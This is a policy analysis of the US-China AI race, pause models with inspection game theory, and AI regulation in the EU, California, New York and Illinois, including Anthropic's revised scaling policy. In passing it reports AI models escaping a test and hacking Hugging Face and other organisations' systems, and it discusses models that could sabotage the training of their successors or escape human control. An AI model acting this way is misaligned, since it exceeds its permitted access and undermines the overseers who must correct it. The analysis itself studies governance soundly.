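How far behind a model appears depends heavily on the tests used. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on a popular index weighted towards coding and agent tasks, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the frontier in hacking.

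Some reports give the US-China AI gap as a percentage. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% and called it "effectively closed". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These percentages are hard to convert into a lead in time, because the last few points on a test may be the hardest to gain.

All the estimates in the table measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A government considering a pause needs to know how long China would take to match today's American models. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its release in April 2026. That projection extends a trend from years when American companies kept advancing, so China could take longer if they paused.

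The lead may also be longer than the gap between release dates, since Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. Chinese developers have less computing power, partly because of US chip controls, so they can run fewer copies of an equally good model. On this evidence, the United States would probably keep its lead if it paused for a few months, but would lose it if it paused for several years.

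### Does being ahead decide the outcome?

Advocates of racing often expect AI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, so a head start of a few months could become a huge gap. Rendall and colleagues describe the military fear behind this view, that AI might find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles and so remove its nuclear deterrent. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. If Fearon is right, a country that falls behind loses wealth and influence but keeps its deterrent.

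The economic value of a lead is uncertain too. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open models, which anyone can download. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Racing also becomes more dangerous if countries believe that a lead brings domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country facing domination has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. And if progress becomes so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive, developers will have very little time to find out whether their models are safe.

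### Are Chinese models less safe?

The evidence on misuse mostly supports the fourth premise. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tests that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested, but less often than other Chinese models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 also helped with hacking operations. Anyone can download these models and remove their safeguards.

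These tests measure how easily people can misuse a model, which is a different danger from losing control of it. Even if Chinese developers are also less careful about control, safety methods can spread abroad just as capabilities do. A leader that used a pause to find and publish better methods could make its rival's models safer as well as its own.

### What a country can buy with its lead

Spending a lead on safety means stopping or slowing capability research while still ahead, and using the time and computing power for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates what this would achieve by adding a foreign follower to the takeoff model from the previous section. The follower starts six months behind, a figure that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's scenario and that is close to the measured gap.

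The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap G each month, the follower catches a halted leader after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

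If the follower is six months behind, has been keeping pace, and gets 80% of its progress from diffusion, then δ is 0.133 and δG/a is 4. The follower would need ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months, to catch up with a leader that stopped, so a country six months ahead could stop for about a year before losing its lead. Nobody has measured the 80% share, though. Gan sets the strength of diffusion to match AI Futures Project's judgment that catching up would take about 12 months.

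During the pause, the leader can move the half of its computing power that it used for capability research into safety. In this model, that makes safety knowledge grow about 2.2 times as fast, and a year at that rate cuts the hazard at any given capability and speed by almost 90%. The leader then restarts with four times as much computing power, so its takeoff period takes about 11 months instead of 18, and a 12-month pause delays the finish by only about five months.

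| What the leader does while the follower races | Probability of catastrophe if the danger ends when one country finishes | Probability if the follower stays dangerous until it finishes too |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives the computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives it to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
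| Slows whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The pause looks very effective in the first column but almost useless in the second, because the first column assumes that the winner can end the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by using its own AI defensively. Without that assumption, the follower's safety matters most. If the follower absorbed half of the leader's safety progress, the figure for a pause with safety research would fall from 94% to 47%.

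A rule that works at home can also fail when there is a foreign rival. If the follower is ignored, the risk ceiling lowers the probability that the leader's own models cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But it slows the leader most near the end of the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up and have equally dangerous models. The best common rule in the previous section, which left 0.06% of computing power for capability research, would let the follower overtake the leader after about 14 months. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep using at least 0.85%, and then it finishes with almost no time left to respond to its rival.

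### Why a joint pause pays both countries but gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, so the pause can last longer. Gan finds that a 12-month joint pause leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29% from a pause by the leader alone. The probability falls to 7% with a 24-month joint pause and 2.3% with a 36-month one. These figures again assume that the danger ends when one country finishes. If it doesn't, the probability with a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

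Gan models whether two governments would agree to pause AI development. Each values survival at 1 and control over the outcome at 4, and they split the 4 equally if both pause or both race. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 from a joint pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 from a race. If one secretly advances while the other waits, it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without inspections, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both race.

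Inspections help because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart, which leaves both countries with 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability q, the cheat can expect 3.2 − 2.2q. Complying yields 2.5, so cheating is no better once q reaches about 32%. Fairly light inspection can therefore deter cheating, even though it would fail to catch a cheat in time about two times in three.

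Inspectors need to catch a cheating follower before it draws level with the paused leader. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep adding computing power, so the later a follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up. Inspectors then have to find cheating faster, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement to each country after inspection costs |
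|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After about 19 months, the agreement is worth less than the 1.0 that each country gets from racing. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, the countries never agree. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and checking that they do, extends the limit to about 25 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, which is too soon for any agreement at Gan's original inspection cost. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year US–China pause, far longer than any of these limits.

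A very dangerous race can also weaken deterrence. If governments believed that racing carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would keep waiting rather than restart, even if it caught its rival cheating. The rival would know this and could cheat without fear of retaliation. In that case, an agreement becomes possible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous, and it stops being possible after about ten months.

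Gan has no evidence for the values placed on survival and control, so the dates are only illustrations. The general result depends on computing power growing during the pause, which suggests that a treaty limiting both research and new data centres would last longer. The result also depends on the third premise. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts and still finishes first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

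### When leaders and followers take more risk

In Gan's model, the follower runs at full speed regardless of its position. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let both countries choose how much risk to take. The countries gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck, so the one behind can catch up. In each period, a country can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both countries.

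A closer race can be more or less dangerous, depending on how hostile the countries are. If hostility is moderate, or the follower is far behind, the follower does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. If hostility is high and the follower is fairly close, it cuts corners because it cannot win otherwise, which may push the leader to take more risks too. In that case, the danger falls if the follower catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a running race, where runners far behind give up and those level with the leader don't need to cheat, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner.

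China is a few months behind the US, so if relations are bad enough, it is probably tempted to gamble. A US slowdown that let China catch up would then reduce that temptation. If relations were better, the same slowdown could add to the danger by giving China a technology it was ready to deploy.

Safety research can also increase the total risk in this model, because making a technology somewhat safer may lead a country to deploy a powerful version that it would otherwise have avoided. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the total risk, and that level is lower when the countries are more hostile. A country that uses its lead for safety research therefore needs to make enough progress to outweigh the extra risks that others will take because of it.

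### When a pause is in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which each country would choose to pause out of self-interest. In their model, winning safely has a payoff of 1 and losing control of AI has a payoff of −C. Racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. Pausing removes that risk but makes winning less likely. The table applies their formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing and a small advantage in capability greatly raises the chance of winning.

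| Starting position | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The countries are level | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9: both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | C above 8.9 |
| The leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice | C below 1.4 | C from 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the follower races | C above 3.6 |

The leader can pause and still have a good chance of winning. Against a follower that keeps racing, pausing lowers that chance from 88% to 62%. If losing is less harmful, with the loser keeping 30% of the value of a safe win, the level of C at which both pause falls from 3.6 to 2.2.

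C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. A government would choose to pause in every case in the table if it thought the step from defeat to human extinction was ten times as bad as the step from victory to defeat. Roussel and colleagues argue that such fears are growing, citing expert warnings, opinion polls, international summits and the 2023 US executive order on AI safety. But the revocation of that order in 2025 shows that official concern can also fall.

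Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by listing dangers that even the winner of a race would face. AI might escape human control suddenly, or people might gradually hand over power to it. A small group might use obedient AI to seize power, rivals might start a war to avoid defeat, or a series of smaller shocks might cause society to collapse. These dangers have different causes, so doubting one gives little reason to dismiss the others. Racing leaves less time to deal with any of them.

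Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to help with their work, so slowing capabilities would slow safety too. Gan's main results don't include this effect, because they are based on safety research being equally productive at every level of capability. If the advocates are right, an early pause would achieve less than Gan estimates.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what governments want. Gan assumes that governments value controlling the outcome four times as much as surviving without control. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that is equivalent to a C of 0.25, far below the level at which anyone pauses alone. Gan therefore finds that restraint needs inspections and the threat of a response, whereas Roussel and colleagues find that fear of catastrophe can be enough. The papers also differ on whether the rival can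 be influenced. Gan's simulations fix the trailing rival's course in advance, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on being able to change it.

### The bills before the US Congress

Several proposals in Congress would restrain American developers without binding foreign ones. None had become law by early December 2026. That month, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

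Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

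The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is stricter. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to a November 2026 article in Reason. Casar has since called for prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

These bills would use up different amounts of the American lead. Requiring approval before release would delay sales, but a company could keep improving its models internally while it waits. The speed limits in the SAFE AI Act and the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would slow development itself. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, the length of the whole takeoff period in Gan's scenario.

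None of these provisions, as reported, depends on China or any other country accepting a similar limit. Such a condition could change how a rival responds. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a rival facing an unconditional limit gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the limit lapses as soon as the rival races, the rival gets only 2 by racing, so it does better by holding back. The condition works only if the United States can detect racing quickly and still has enough of a lead to respond.

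## How one jurisdiction's rules spread abroad or are weakened by competition

A country's rules can hold back foreign companies as well as its own, which weakens the case against acting alone. Foreign companies that want to sell in a strict market have to follow its rules, and some find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California had stricter limits on car exhaust than other states, and carmakers could not afford to lose sales there. German carmakers that already built cars to American standards then supported stricter limits in Europe, where their rivals would have to catch up.

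Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, later described a Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread in the same way. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers both a de facto effect, in which companies outside the EU choose to follow EU rules, and a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules.

The opposite prediction is that strict rules cause leakage, where the restricted activity moves to places or companies the rules do not cover. Companies leave or threaten to leave, and the government relaxes its rules to keep them. Vogel called this the Delaware effect, after the state where many American companies register for its company law.

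### What decides whether a rule spreads

Suppose a developer makes $2 billion a year in profit in a jurisdiction that passes a strict safety rule. The developer can follow the rule worldwide, build a separate version for that jurisdiction, or leave and lose the $2 billion. If following the rule worldwide costs $0.5 billion a year and a separate version costs $0.8 billion, the developer would follow it worldwide, and the rule would spread. If the rule makes the product less attractive elsewhere, following it worldwide might cost $1.5 billion, and the developer would build the separate version. If both options cost more than $2 billion, it would leave.

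A large market keeps companies from leaving, but they apply its rules elsewhere only if making separate versions of the product would cost more than following the rules everywhere. Bradford adds that the regulator needs the expertise to enforce strict rules, and that whatever it regulates must be hard to move. Sales to customers meet this last condition better than laboratories do, because a company can move a laboratory but customers rarely emigrate to escape a safety rule.

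No developer wants to pay to train a separate frontier model for each jurisdiction, but developers can easily use software to change a model's filters and features by location.

| Example of a rule | Can a developer avoid it by moving? | Can it confine the effect to one region? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that train models here must take certain precautions | Yes, by training elsewhere | No, because the same model serves all its customers |
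| Developers must have taken certain precautions in training any model sold here | No, unless it gives up the market | Only by training a second model |
| Models sold here must label their output | No, unless it gives up the market | Yes, with a software setting |

A rule that applies only to sales also misses models that a developer keeps for internal use, which may be its most capable ones.

### Europe's rules for AI models

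The EU AI Act, published in July 2024, applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Developers of models trained with at least 10²³ operations must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model was trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or if the EU's AI Office designates it, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against attack.

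The Act describes these duties broadly, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went far beyond the Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way.

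Companies expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines if they signed the EU code of practice, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Signing the EU's code is weak evidence that a company changed what it does. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy on which safeguards it would apply as its models became more capable. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's rules. CSIS also cites an Oxford study that found a great deal of alignment between company frameworks and the code. The code's requirement for outside evaluation is stricter than what the frameworks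 require, and the industry objected that it went beyond the Act. But a company can skip outside evaluation if its model resembles one already considered safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators.

Delays and withheld products are clearer examples of changed conduct, and they show how easily companies can treat Europe separately. In 2024, Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 denied EU companies and residents the right to use the versions that process images. Apple kept Apple Intelligence off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple blamed an EU competition law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not cause either delay, since they applied only from August 2025. Both cases were the opposite of a Brussels effect, because European customers waited while customers elsewhere got the product unchanged.

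Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for AI models by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining a company up to 3% of its global turnover, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined at most $1.5 billion. Losing the European market could cost it far more, so the power to restrict access is probably the stronger deterrent.

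The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that by November the Commission was also pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into outside organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The answers could document real changes in conduct, but an open letter that Uuk summarises warns that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and urges the EU to build the capacity to check them.

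The incidents also exposed the weakness of a law tied to sales. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If it does not, a developer could take large risks before release and still meet every European requirement at release.

### What the EU postponed

In June 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. One official reason was that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according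 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* implementation timeline.

Fear of foreign competition also played a part. Supporters of the changes cited simplification and the need to protect Europe's competitiveness, according to Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly buy time.

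The delay only partly supports the prediction that competition weakens strict rules. The EU postponed duties that fall mostly on companies selling AI for particular uses, but kept the timetable for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that matters most for frontier developers. But competition had already affected that part before the Act passed. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, France and Germany cited competitiveness when they successfully lobbied for weaker requirements on these models.

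Chatham House finds that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Many governments that might have copied the EU have given up on binding rules or have put their relations with Washington and Beijing first.

### California, New York and Illinois

California first tried a stricter law than Europe's. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers, auditors and suppliers of computing power, and required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. Experts told CSIS that even firm supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found it too burdensome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after strong opposition from the industry.

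A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Industry lobbying weakened this bill too, as Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). For example, in July 2025 legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but they later removed it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and report to the state's emergency office on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks.

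New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California enacted SB 53, but the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, adopted SB 53's thresholds. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The table draws on CSIS's comparison.

| | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
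| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Illinois acted after California and New York but kept the outside evaluation they had dropped, so the states have not simply competed to be lenient. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws, which would be a de jure California effect. But only the version that had survived industry opposition spread. Provisions such as the shutdown requirement were in SB 1047, an earlier California bill, but not in the later laws.

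CSIS doubts that the American and European rules are similar because of a Brussels effect. Most of the state bills reused the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and EU negotiators took it as a benchmark. Many of the same people also worked on several of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code, and the same few companies lobbied everywhere. CSIS calls this "coevolution". Coevolution fits the dates better than a simple export of European law, though some European influence is still possible.

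### New duties and restated practice

The leading developers already did much of what SB 53 requires. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer can meet the duty to publish information about a new model by issuing a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks that many companies already publish. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, but Williams and Freund note that its voluntary risk reports broadly match what SB 53 and the EU code call for. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), from Stanford Law School, concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance.

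SB 53 also leaves developers free to decide what they promise. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, when the law was already in force. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE limits how fast a company may develop AI, so neither would slow the race in Gan's model.

Still, under SB 53, a false statement about catastrophic risk can now break the law as well as damage a company's reputation, and the state receives reports about internal models that the public never sees. The law may also matter more for companies that had lagged behind. In 2025, only three of seven developers reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, according to a Future of Life Institute index that CSIS cites. SB 53 would change conduct if it made the other four test more, but no study has yet shown that it has.

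It is also uncertain how many companies the law reaches. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. If those estimates are right, a developer could compete at the frontier and stay outside the law by training more efficiently. The EU avoids this problem with a lower threshold and the power to designate smaller models.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state's law, SB 53, did not cover the incident. Wiener called the narrower law a mistake. SB 53 concerns catastrophes on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a serious break-in can fall well short of that.

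OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The company may have wanted to repair its reputation. It also had a reason similar to that of Vogel's German carmakers, since a developer that expects to pay for better safeguards anyway loses less if its rivals have to pay for them too.

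### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government can stop state rules from spreading by overriding them, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national standard. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

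None of these measures is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The laws in California, New York and Illinois were still on the books in November 2026.

Pressure from Washington may have worked better in Colorado, whose 2024 law covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. But Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for its retreat.

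Congress has moved towards a bargain in which federal rules for frontier developers replace some state ones. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have restricted state laws for three years. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it would have left existing frontier laws such as Illinois's in place, but one critic said that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it harmful on balance.

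In July, the two representatives introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. Trahan's revision of 19 November instead proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law stays in force if it protects people more than the federal law does. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes this version more likely to advance there.

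Whether a federal law sets a floor or a ceiling for state rules determines whether a California effect can continue inside the United States. A ceiling would stop states from adding audit duties like those in Illinois. Under a floor, Illinois could keep its audit duties, and a developer that has to commission an outside evaluation for Illinois would have little reason to commission a different one for the other 49 states.

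## What companies did when the US government dropped safety rules

The US government has already removed one set of safety rules for frontier AI developers. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. If companies had been doing some safety work only because the order required it, that work should have decreased after the revocation.

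### What the 2023 order required

The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, to make developers report to the Commerce Department. It covered companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Developers had to report:

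- their training plans, and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and how the company guarded them against theft
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things, and what the company had done in response

Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

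These duties were light. Developers had to report their test results, but the order did not require models to pass any test and gave officials no new power to stop a release. Officials got early information about models that rivals and the public could not see, but the order did not limit how fast developers could move.

### What the Action Plan put in its place

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order directing agencies to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that hindered American leadership in AI. It also called for a plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.

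The plan recommended more than 90 measures to speed up innovation, expand data centres and power supply, and strengthen America's position abroad. Under the plan, agencies would look for federal rules that hinder AI and consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money. The plan did not restore the reporting requirement.

The plan still included safety measures. It asked CAISI, the government's testing body, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Federal policy had moved from compulsory reporting to voluntary testing. The plan also recommended screening orders for synthetic DNA and researching how models work and how to control them.

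### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI and Anthropic's testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute stayed in effect after the legal duty to report ended, because they did not depend on the executive order's reporting powers. Both companies had signed voluntarily in August 2024. The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025.

Anthropic also voluntarily kept some reporting to the government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect four months after the revocation, committed the company to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic safeguards. The governance commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) do not include that promise, though by then California law required reports on internal models.

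Companies continued to publish safety reports, but less reliably. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card until weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI also revised its safety framework that month, and critics objected that it had made testing for disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory (Fortune, 2025). The order's revocation cannot directly explain these lapses, because the order had required companies to report to the government, not the public.

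### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the clearest retreat from a written promise on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had first published in 2023. The old policy used if-then rules. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the model needed "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous answers and security that can stop most attackers from stealing the model.

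Under Version 2.2, if Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place at once, it would first look for a temporary measure that gave the same protection. If there was none, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

Anthropic weakened all of this in a footnote, where it reserved the option to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to a risk that already existed. It promised that if it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation.

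The clause had broadened over time. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly for a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended it to any developer whose safeguards fell short and whose actions posed a serious risk. Anthropic's promise to pause had therefore always depended on its rivals. Many people took it as binding, however, and Williams and Freund criticize the company for not correcting them.

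### Three reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its policy. The first was that the policy's thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, which is hard to achieve with ambiguous results.

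The second reason was a political climate opposed to regulation. Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had not yet gained much support at the federal level.

Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND's top security level, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

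The last two reasons are hard to separate. A safeguard that needs the government's help is impossible when the government is not interested. Anthropic had assumed in its old policy that the government would be interested, since it hoped to be coordinating with governments by the time its models reached the higher thresholds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds a collective action argument that if one developer paused while others continued, the world could end up less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

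In Gan's model, by contrast, one developer's restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe even though its rivals keep racing. Anthropic is right only if the safety research and influence it would lose by falling behind matter more than the danger it would remove by slowing down. That may be true of an unusually careful company, but every developer has a motive to believe it is true of itself.

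### What became a recommendation and what stayed binding

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will try to advance those recommendations but does not promise to follow them if other companies don't.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
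|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend safeguards of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
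| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Describe the model's abilities, its monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the model will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automate the work of large research teams | Complete ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and use AI to check the logs | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

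SL4, the security level one below RAND's maximum, is meant to stop states from stealing a model. Anthropic's old policy required it to reach a comparable standard by itself before passing its highest thresholds. The company now promises only its existing ASL-3 security.

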